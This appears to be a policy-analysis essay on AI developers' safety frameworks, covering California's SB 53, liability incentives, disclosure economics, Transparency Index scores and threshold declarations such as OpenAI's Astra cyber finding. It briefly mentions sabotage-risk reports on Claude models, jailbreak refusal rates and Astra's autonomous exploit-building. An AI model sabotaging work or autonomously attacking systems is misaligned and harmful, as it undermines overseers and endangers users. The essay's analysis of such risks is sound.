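Even some supporters of capability-threshold frameworks worried that companies might use them to avoid regulation. Paul Christiano, who founded the research organisation from which METR grew, addressed this in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wanted companies to adopt good policies, which he thought would reduce risk substantially. But he argued that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because not every developer would adopt one, oversight would probably be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety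 than companies would choose. He expected voluntary policies to make effective regulation more likely by showing what rules might look like, and said he would otherwise have had serious reservations about them.

### What developers did about the bills

A company that publishes a framework to shape the law should support bills that turn its practices into legal duties, while one that publishes to avoid regulation should cite its framework as a reason to reject them. Anthropic's record on SB 53 fits the first motive better. It endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, though it said it would have preferred a federal law (Anthropic, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and several other business groups opposed it unless legislators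 amended it.

Anthropic later praised SB 53 for formalising practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Such a law requires relatively little change from Anthropic and makes its competitors adopt similar practices. The support could still be sincere, since a company that believed in its own safeguards would want the same law.

The voluntary frameworks influenced legislators. California's legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made publication an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same wording. This supports Christiano's expectation that voluntary policies would lead to regulation, though it does not prove that the companies published their frameworks for that purpose.

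Supporting one bill can also help prevent a stricter one. SB 53 is milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed, and the companies' own frameworks made a transparency law easy to draft. Calvin's complaint and the companies' statements suggest that the resulting legal minimum is lower in some respects than their voluntary standards. However, the law did not end the demand for regulation, and Illinois added compulsory audits within a year.

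Anthropic sought changes to the Illinois bill too. The Daily Herald reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency by clarifying who could conduct audits, what audits should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. A company might want clearer audit rules to make audits work properly or to make them less demanding, and the changes alone don't show which reason mattered to Anthropic.

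OpenAI had been less supportive of state legislation. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in an August 2025 letter to Newsom it asked California to treat developers that followed the EU code or a federal safety agreement as complying with the state's rules. That would have spared OpenAI from meeting different requirements in every state, but it could also have replaced California's public disclosure duties with the EU's weaker ones. SB 53 as passed allows the state to accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting.

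Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction from the states. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If companies published only to avoid regulation, they would have had less reason to do so after that order. The timing gives this theory little support, because although Anthropic loosened its policy on pausing about ten weeks later, it also began publishing more, and the states kept legislating.

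On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In that respect, it resembles the version of Responsible Care that King and Lenox studied.

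The accord could also help the companies resist state regulation. Illinois had made audits compulsory less than three months earlier, and the signatories can now say that they have a national arrangement. But the Trump administration was trying to restrain state regulation rather than preparing a strict federal law, so the companies had no such federal threat to avert. Several embarrassing security incidents that summer also gave them their own reasons to promise better controls. The accord will be more valuable to the public if the auditors can publish what they find.

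### Why lawyers may prefer a vague promise

A published promise creates legal risk even where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. It could treat broken promises in a safety framework similarly if customers relied on them.

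Suppose a company promises never to release a model without a particular test, and then releases one without it. An investigator can easily compare the promise with what happened. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, the investigator would first have to establish what was appropriate, which makes the vaguer promise safer for the company but less useful to everyone else.

SB 53 creates the same incentive. A company writes its own framework and can be penalised for breaking it, so each firm commitment it adds creates another possible violation. The requirement to cover ten subjects limits how much a company can leave out, and New York's demand for detail may limit it further, but neither law specifies how strict a commitment must be.

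The wording of OpenAI's compliance document is consistent with this incentive. OpenAI says that it "may" seek input from external experts and that it estimates risk in tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Anthropic also reduces its legal exposure by presenting most of its plans as public goals rather than hard commitments. But neither example shows that lawyers were responsible. OpenAI was already promising to "sufficiently minimize" risks in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, and Karnofsky gives reasons for Anthropic's change that are unrelated to liability. Researchers who don't yet know which test will work also have good reason not to name one.

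In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation may make companies more careful about what they promise, though it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

Selling shares to the public also exposes a company to lawsuits from investors. American investors can seek damages if the offering documents misstate a fact important to the investment, or mislead by omitting one. Courts usually dismiss suits over vaguely optimistic statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously, because reasonable investors don't rely on them. Congress has also given some protection to predictions that come with meaningful warnings, but not to those made in initial public offerings. A company preparing to go public, as Anthropic has been since its confidential filing, therefore has reason to describe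 the dangers of its products at length and make few firm promises about what it will do.

These rules can encourage silence, but they can also lead a company to reveal more about risks, since a warning protects it if something later goes wrong. Their main drawback is that they discourage commitments, so readers may learn more about what could happen and less about what the company will do to prevent it.

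### What legal pressure would produce

If companies publish mainly because they must, their documents should follow the statutory lists closely and appear around the legal deadlines. Companies that a law does not cover should publish much less. Those that publish should release summaries and give regulators fuller material under confidentiality rules, and they should seldom volunteer internal-use assessments or minor lapses. New kinds of disclosure should appear when a law requires them, such as audit reports in Illinois from 2028.

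If a company wants to shape the law, we would expect it to publish early and explain its methods well enough for legislators to copy them. We would also expect it to support bills that make those methods compulsory, even when the bills require it to disclose failures. A company trying to prevent regulation would probably publish most when a strict bill has a good chance of passing, and publish less or weaken its promises when that chance falls. Its safeguards would probably be slightly weaker than those required by the law it hopes to avoid.

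A company that fears liability can be expected to replace firm rules with goals and specific tests with "appropriate" ones, particularly in documents that courts or regulators can enforce. It can also be expected to amend a commitment before breaking it, since California penalises a breach but allows a change if the company publishes it with reasons. It is harder to explain by legal pressure alone why a company would disclose an embarrassing lapse when no law requires it, or make a precise promise that a court could enforce.

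## What developers disclose and what they withhold

A developer that has tested its model can publish the results or withhold them. If careful companies usually publish, readers will start to treat silence as a bad sign, and companies that would rather not publish will come under pressure to do so. Economists have worked out when this pressure leads nearly every company to publish, and what weakens it.

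### When silence counts against a company

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) model sellers who know how good their products are. These sellers can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check their claims. Sellers with the best products disclose first, since buyers would otherwise take them for average. The sellers that are still silent then look worse as a group, so the best of them disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until all but the worst have disclosed.

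Suppose five firms would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test (the numbers are invented), and readers assume that any firm that withholds its score has the average score of all the firms that withhold theirs. A firm discloses if its score, minus what it loses by disclosing, is higher than that average.

| Firms still silent | Score readers give each | Who discloses if it is free | Who discloses if it costs 15 |
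|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 | 90 (keeps 75) and 70 (keeps 55) |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 (keeps 35) |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 | Nobody (30 would keep only 15) |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody | Does not arise |

When disclosure is free, only the worst firm stays silent, and readers can work out its score anyway. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia (1983) added a proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers because rivals can use what it discloses. At a cost of 15, the firms that scored 10 and 30 both stay silent, and readers credit each with 20. The firm that scored 30 stays silent because disclosing would raise its rating by only 10 points and cost it 15. Its silence adds 10 points to the rating of the firm that scored 10, because readers cannot tell the two apart. At a cost of 25, the firm that scored 50 would also stay silent.

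An AI developer reveals little to rivals by publishing how often its model refuses dangerous requests, but could reveal a lot by publishing how much computing power it used for training. It may therefore publish the refusal rate and withhold the computing figure even if it has nothing shameful to hide.

Unravelling also depends on readers knowing that the developer has something to disclose. If they cannot tell whether it ran a test, its silence may mean either a bad result or no result. The models also assume that claims are verifiable. A safety score that nobody outside the company can reproduce is closer to cheap talk, and publishing it puts less pressure on rivals to disclose theirs.

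### Accepted reasons for withholding

Even people who want more disclosure accept that developers should keep some things secret. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes the exemption in the Seoul commitments, which lets companies withhold information if publishing it would make harm more likely or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commits its developer to publishing a model's risk classification while taking care to protect commercially sensitive information and minimise "information hazards", which are facts that are dangerous for people to know.

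| Text | Grounds for withholding | What the company still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Greater risk; disproportionate harm to commercial interests | Fuller information for trusted bodies, such as its home government |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Wherever necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety" | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy | An effort to keep redactions to a minimum |
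| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws | A description of "the character and justification of the redaction", and a full copy kept for five years |

Withholding information is easiest to defend when it protects public safety. A system card that printed a model's correct answer to a question about a failed step in growing a pathogen would help an attacker. Publishing security details can help attackers too. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would plant fake model weights to catch intruders but did not say where, and it explained that it kept the whole list of plans general to avoid weakening its defences.

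Privacy is a reason to withhold evidence of misuse when it consists of real people's conversations. The law can also require secrecy. OpenAI plans to consult the American government about nuclear and radiological risks partly because classified information is hard to handle. It is harder to judge when trade secrets justify withholding information, because almost anything about how a company builds its models might help a competitor.

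The Seoul exemption limits this last ground by requiring a company to weigh its commercial interest against the benefit to society, a proportionality requirement that Belfield stresses. OpenAI's clause has no such test, and its "such as" allows grounds that it does not name. SB 53 does not require this weighing either, but it requires companies to explain their redactions as far as they can without revealing the protected information. Companies must also keep the full text, so the attorney general could ask for it.

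### Telling a safety redaction from a commercial one

Readers cannot tell from a redaction whether it hides instructions for making a weapon or a poor test result. A company's stated reason for withholding something may also be incomplete. Belfield notes that companies have often called their training data commercially sensitive, and a dataset that rivals lack is valuable. But critics allege that fuller disclosure would also reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits, which could be true even if the data is commercially sensitive.

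If one company publishes information and comes to no harm, a rival that withholds the same information on safety grounds needs a stronger justification. Companies' measures to prevent the theft of model weights are an example. An earlier study found that, at the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to adopt such measures had published nothing about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of 13 companies described theirs in enough detail to meet its standard in 2025. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

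The case for secrecy is also weaker when outsiders could find the information anyway. A company might hide the location of a data centre to protect it from attack, but Belfield points out that satellite data can reveal the power plants and grid connections that serve a very large one.

Sometimes a company can publish its conclusion and share the details only with someone it trusts. Belfield suggests that a developer could say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which of five recognised security levels it has reached. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with government AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Companies therefore disclose more than their public documents show, though the public cannot know how much more.

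Readers of a redacted report can only guess whether each redaction fits its stated reason and whether the company's conclusion still holds once the hidden evidence is included, but an outside reviewer with the unredacted text can check both. When Anthropic's policy requires such a review, Anthropic promises reviewers "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" to the Risk Report and says the review will be public.

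But a reviewer who sees only the document cannot find what the company left out of it. In February 2026, Anthropic published what it called the "external-facing version" of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The phrase suggests that a fuller version exists inside the company. If a company writes a separate text for the public, it may leave material out without marking the gaps as redactions. This is one reason METR's new access to the information that Anthropic's own risk team uses could be more useful than an unredacted report.

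The reviewer also needs to be free to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The paper recommends that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, so that readers can examine the reasoning and tell firm findings from tentative ones. It acknowledges that detailed reports are more likely to expose vulnerabilities or proprietary information, which may make companies less willing to volunteer.

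### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what AI companies disclose. Wan and colleagues, at Stanford and other American universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards.

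Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, submitted reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

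Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a final average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% a year earlier.

The fall in the average score exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the rest stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for saying that its model generated text, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. No newer edition seems to exist, and in October Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40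 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 results as the latest.

These are the scores of six large developers on the subjects closest to their safety frameworks and trade secrets:

| Subject (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Amazon | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks (5) | 60% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards applied to the model (5) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
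| Capabilities (4) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Sources of training data (12) | 25% | 8% | 33% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| Computing (9) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 22% | 11% |

Wan and colleagues find that companies generally disclose less about risks than about capabilities, because good capability scores sell products while admitted risks may invite lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI are exceptions, each earning three of the five points for risks but only one of the four for capabilities. They were the first two companies to publish safety frameworks, which commit them to testing for dangerous abilities and so give them results to report. With so few indicators per subject, though, a single point makes a large difference.

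Disclosure about data and computing follows the pattern Verrecchia's model predicts. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's o3 model only one point on the first 29 indicators, because OpenAI named its web crawler and explained how websites can block it. OpenAI earned no point for saying it used "rigorous filtering" on its data, because it did not explain what the filtering involved. The report lists the size of the dataset, the hardware and the amount of computing as "Not disclosed".

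Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that differences in disclosure mainly reflect how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, since some disclose almost everything and others almost nothing under the same industry-wide conditions. But some companies would reveal more to their competitors than others by disclosing the same kind of information. OpenAI would learn little of use from IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, whereas IBM or Google might learn a good deal from the equivalent figure for an OpenAI model. Wan and colleagues themselves observe that the models thought to use the most computing belong to the developers who disclose least about it.

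### System cards and Risk Reports, item by item

The Index covers models current in May 2025, including Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and many of its indicators concern information that developers put in system cards. The Index and the companies' own policies together give a reasonable picture of what readers can expect developers to disclose.

| Item | Status | What readers usually get |
|---|---|---|
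| Test results | Usually present at Anthropic and OpenAI, less often elsewhere | Scores on named tests, rarely with enough detail to repeat them |
| Pass marks | Often vague | A threshold in words, and sometimes the score that would count as reaching it |
| Elicitation effort | Vague | A general account of how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability |
| Safeguard performance | Present at a few companies | A list of safeguards, and less often figures on how well they work |
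| Internal use | Mostly absent from system cards | Some coverage in Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Dissent | Almost always absent | The company's final view |
| Reasons for release | Usually present at Anthropic and OpenAI | A summary in the system card, and a longer argument in a Risk Report |

**Test results.** Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. No company disclosed how much its models' training data overlapped with the tests. A model may do well on questions it saw in training, so a high score can overstate its ability.

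Seven companies disclosed thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high or add safeguards. Readers also need to know which test score would indicate that a model had reached a threshold. In its system card for Claude 4, Anthropic described a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those without it scored 25%. From these figures alone, a reader can tell that the model helped, but not whether it helped enough to reach a threshold. OpenAI sets indicative scores before testing, but does not include them in its list of what it will publish.

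**Elicitation effort.** A weak test result may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the models. The company had already recorded these gaps in its internal Capability Report, so staff with access to it could learn of them before the public did.

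**Safeguard performance.** Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added after the main training, and five explained which risks each was meant to reduce. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of whether the safeguards worked, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat them. Secrecy is easier to justify here than elsewhere, because a full set of prompts that defeated a safeguard would help attackers.

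**Internal use.** *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) considers two ways to report on models that companies use internally. A section in each system card would be convenient, but could omit uses unrelated to the model being released, such as ongoing AI research. The paper favors a separate report at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, which would not depend on product launches and would fit laws that already require periodic reports. Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, come closest to this. The assessments of internal use that California law requires go to the state and stay confidential.

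**Dissent.** Under OpenAI's framework, the company records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice or decide without it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major deployment but doesn't promise to say whether the group disagreed, so readers might never learn that leaders had overruled it. Anthropic came closer to publishing dissent in October 2025, when it released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, together with critical reviews by METR and one of its internal teams.

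A system card may report that a model passed its tests and that its safeguards were adequate without explaining how the two findings are connected. Anthropic designed its Risk Reports to connect the model's abilities, the ways someone could use it to cause harm, and its safeguards. The reports must also discuss gaps between what Anthropic does and what it recommends for the industry. This gives critics a specific argument to criticize, as METR did with the February report's section on automated research.

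### Whether the tests support the conclusions

Readers need more than a published score to judge whether a test was any good. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), because existing reports on chemical and biological evaluations often gave outsiders too little information to judge their quality. The standard lists 28 things a developer should report, grouped into six categories, and includes model examples of good reporting. Developers can also use it as a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it, and argues that fuller reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

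*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for bringing together published evaluation results, warns that developers may treat a high score for complete reporting as proof of a good evaluation. For example, a company could earn a high score by documenting every detail of a test that is far too easy. Those details would help a careful reader see the problem, but a customer who looked only at the score would be misled.

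Among independent reviewers, Wan and colleagues measured whether companies disclosed particular facts, while METR assessed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic's February Risk Report contained enough detail for METR to find faults in its reasoning, which a shorter document would not have allowed. If customers or journalists punish Anthropic for those faults and ignore rivals that published too little to criticise, companies have a reason to publish less.

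### Late and missing system cards

Some of the best-known lapses occurred in 2025, before any American state required a report at launch. OpenAI released its deep research system to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February. Some customers therefore used the system for three weeks before the public could read the card's warning about novices and biological threats. OpenAI said it had completed its safety testing before launch.

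Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The late card may explain why Google was not among the four companies that the Index credited with publishing risk evaluations at launch.

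When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April, it did not publish a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. This was consistent with its framework, which promises disclosure only for "major deployments" and lets OpenAI decide which deployments are major. But even a model less capable than the company's best can be new to the many developers who build products with it.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August. In the meantime, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not yet public. Readers could not tell whether xAI was hiding poor results, had not finished writing them up or saw no reason to hurry. Silence of this kind puts little pressure on a company if its customers do not care which explanation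 is right.

California has since removed some of these excuses by requiring large developers to publish their report on a new frontier model before or when they make the model available to others. The law makes an exception when outsiders receive a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it, so a developer probably could not avoid the requirement by calling a widely available product experimental. Whether the law counts a model as frontier depends on how much computing was used to train it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish that figure, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model released without a report should have had one.

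### Which explanation fits best

The market explanation fits the broad pattern of disclosure. Nearly every company publishes the capability scores that help sell its models, while far fewer publish risk evaluations. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all ranked in the middle of the Index. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

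The four companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest, which is some evidence that business customers ask for transparency. But four is a small sample, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may also have had fewer valuable secrets to protect.

Legal requirements and risks explain what all the companies disclose better than they explain why some disclose more than others. Every company published its terms of use and acceptable-use rules, which help to protect it in court. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly for disclosing more about how people use their models rather than about risks. The Index came out in December 2025, after California passed SB 53 but before the law took effect, so it cannot show how much companies disclose under that law.

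Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that rivals need to copy their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. If developers published mainly to set a standard for others, more of them would release this material. Anthropic's detailed safeguard plans are a better example of standard-setting, but they are unusual.

The best evidence for the accountability explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI reported on risks and safeguards before any American state required it, and that Anthropic admitted some of its own tests were weak. Reporting on internal use and dissent would do more to make companies accountable, because outsiders have no other way to learn about them, but most developers leave both out. Some of this secrecy protects the public or valuable trade secrets. But protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to hide whether a safety group objected to a release,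 since a competitor could do very little with that information.

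## Whether developers report that a threshold has been crossed

A safety framework changes little until the developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, which triggers the promised safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each make this decision about their own models. If the safeguards are expensive or the framework calls for a pause, the company benefits from concluding that its model is still below the threshold.

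In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes feeling pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked the abilities that would cross a threshold, or that its safeguards were on track, since either finding would avoid a pause. He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of its models crossing two high thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, within about two years. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, which he thought would require a pause or something close to it. He expected little public benefit from declaring that a threshold had been crossed, since outsiders would probably have found the evidence unconvincing.

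Williams and Freund, who are outside the company, describe the same incentive and add that it could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. An escape clause in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund think relying on this clause would have replaced one bad incentive with another, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing risk even if it added a lot.

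### A model of the decision

Suppose a developer has finished its tests and thinks there is a probability p that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing costs C, which covers the safeguards, the delay and any lost sales. If the developer stays silent and the model has in fact crossed, outsiders find out with probability d, and the developer then loses L in trust, business and fines. Silence has an expected cost of p × d × L, so the developer declares when

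C < p × d × L.

Let d be 0.5 and L be 100 (all numbers are invented). The expected loss from silence is then 50p. If declaring causes a loss of 20, the developer declares when p is above 0.4, and if it causes a loss of 5, when p is above 0.1. If it causes a loss of 60, the developer never declares, because the expected loss from silence is only 50 even when the crossing is certain.

Declaring that a threshold has been crossed can also bring the developer a gain, R, because researchers may admire its candour and customers may take the warning as an advertisement. The developer then declares when C − R < p × d × L.

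| Cost of declaring | Declares if there is no gain | Declares if the gain is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | When p is above 0.1 | Always |
| 20 | When p is above 0.4 | When p is above 0.1 |
| 60 | Never | When p is above 0.9 |

The same test results can therefore lead to different announcements. If declaring brings no gain, a developer that puts p at 0.3 will declare if the safeguards cost 5 and keep quiet if they cost 20. Silence is also less reassuring when the safeguards cost more. At a cost of 5, readers can infer from silence that the developer thinks a crossing is unlikely, but at a cost of 60 they can infer nothing. If declaring costs 5 and brings in 15, the developer will declare even when it is sure the model has not crossed the threshold.

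The chance that outsiders would discover an unreported threshold crossing varies with the type of danger. Once a model is on sale, they can see how good it is at breaking into computer systems, but hardly anyone can lawfully test whether it would help a novice grow a pathogen. Only people inside a company can see how much AI speeds up its own research, unless the company gives outsiders access.

In the model, the developer knows p. In practice, staff have to estimate it, and those who dread a result may ask for one more test or give more weight to the reassuring ones, without lying. The model also leaves out conscience. Some developers may declare because they believe in the rule or because they fear the harm itself, most of which would fall on other people and so would not appear in L.

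### The zone of ambiguity

If tests gave clear answers, p would be close to 0 or 1 and the incentive would matter less. Anthropic's hope that crossed thresholds would create consensus about risk depended on clear answers.

Anthropic found that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick and easy biology tests it can run, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, because a person who can get correct answers from a chatbot may still fail at the lab work. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

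Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky writes, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation the "grey zone" and expects developers to stay in it for a long time.

Under precautionary classification, an inconclusive result is enough to require safeguards. The advantage is that developers don't have to wait for proof that a model can help kill people before they act.

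A precautionary declaration is much less useful for persuading others. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty gives it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in these circumstances would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

A developer's willingness to take precautions also depends on how burdensome they are. It can readily act on a 0.2 probability that a model has crossed a threshold if that means running some classifiers, but not if it means stopping work for a year. When the evidence is ambiguous, the burden of the safeguards can therefore determine whether the developer reports that the threshold has been crossed.

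### The declarations of 2025 and early 2026

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology (OpenAI) | Treated as High as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Treated as High as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Could not rule it out |
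| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Met the threshold |

Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. The published evidence included the trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon and scored much better with the model's help. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that a user could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". Kaplan was describing a risk the company could not rule out, which fits Karnofsky's later account.

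Anthropic had its classifiers and security controls ready when it released the model, and published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard. It later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. Two changes to the policy had made the declaration less burdensome than it might have been. Anthropic had narrowed the list of attackers its security had to withstand in the same month. It had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not fully done so.

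When Obsolete asked about this second change, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards. Anthropic later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the company had originally promised. Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Claude Opus 4, so readers had to accept that finding without being able to see the tests it had once said it would define.

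OpenAI gave notice before it first classified a system as High. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the threshold in biology, and outlined stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use other tools, as High. OpenAI activated the safeguards even though, as it wrote in the system card, it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. There seems to be no public figure for the cost of these safeguards.

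In February 2026 OpenAI used the same approach for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran classifiers on the traffic, and looked for offenders afterwards. It says it has strengthened these protections with every launch since. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI also rated High, refused only 59% of the disallowed requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so the other protections had to catch the rest.

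Google DeepMind can report that a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level (CCL), because it sets an alert threshold below each one to give itself time to prepare before a later model reaches the CCL. In the 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the CCL, and that it was speeding up work on safeguards. It reported a similar alert about CBRN weapons for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In terms of the model above, the public learns from an alert that p has risen, while the developer avoids most of C. That makes early reporting more likely. It could also let a company keep avoiding most of C if model after model passed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL.

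### Astra

Astra is the only model that OpenAI has placed at Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It gave the threshold's definition and said that evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments had shown significant advances, but it published no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

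Before resolving the doubt, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, tightened access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools, including training and tests. Such a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it, because it might attack other systems on its own.

OpenAI published the full evidence on 1 September, when it announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text. During the test, it also found and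 used two previously unknown flaws.

Experts then tried Astra on well-protected software. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to give an ordinary user's account full control.

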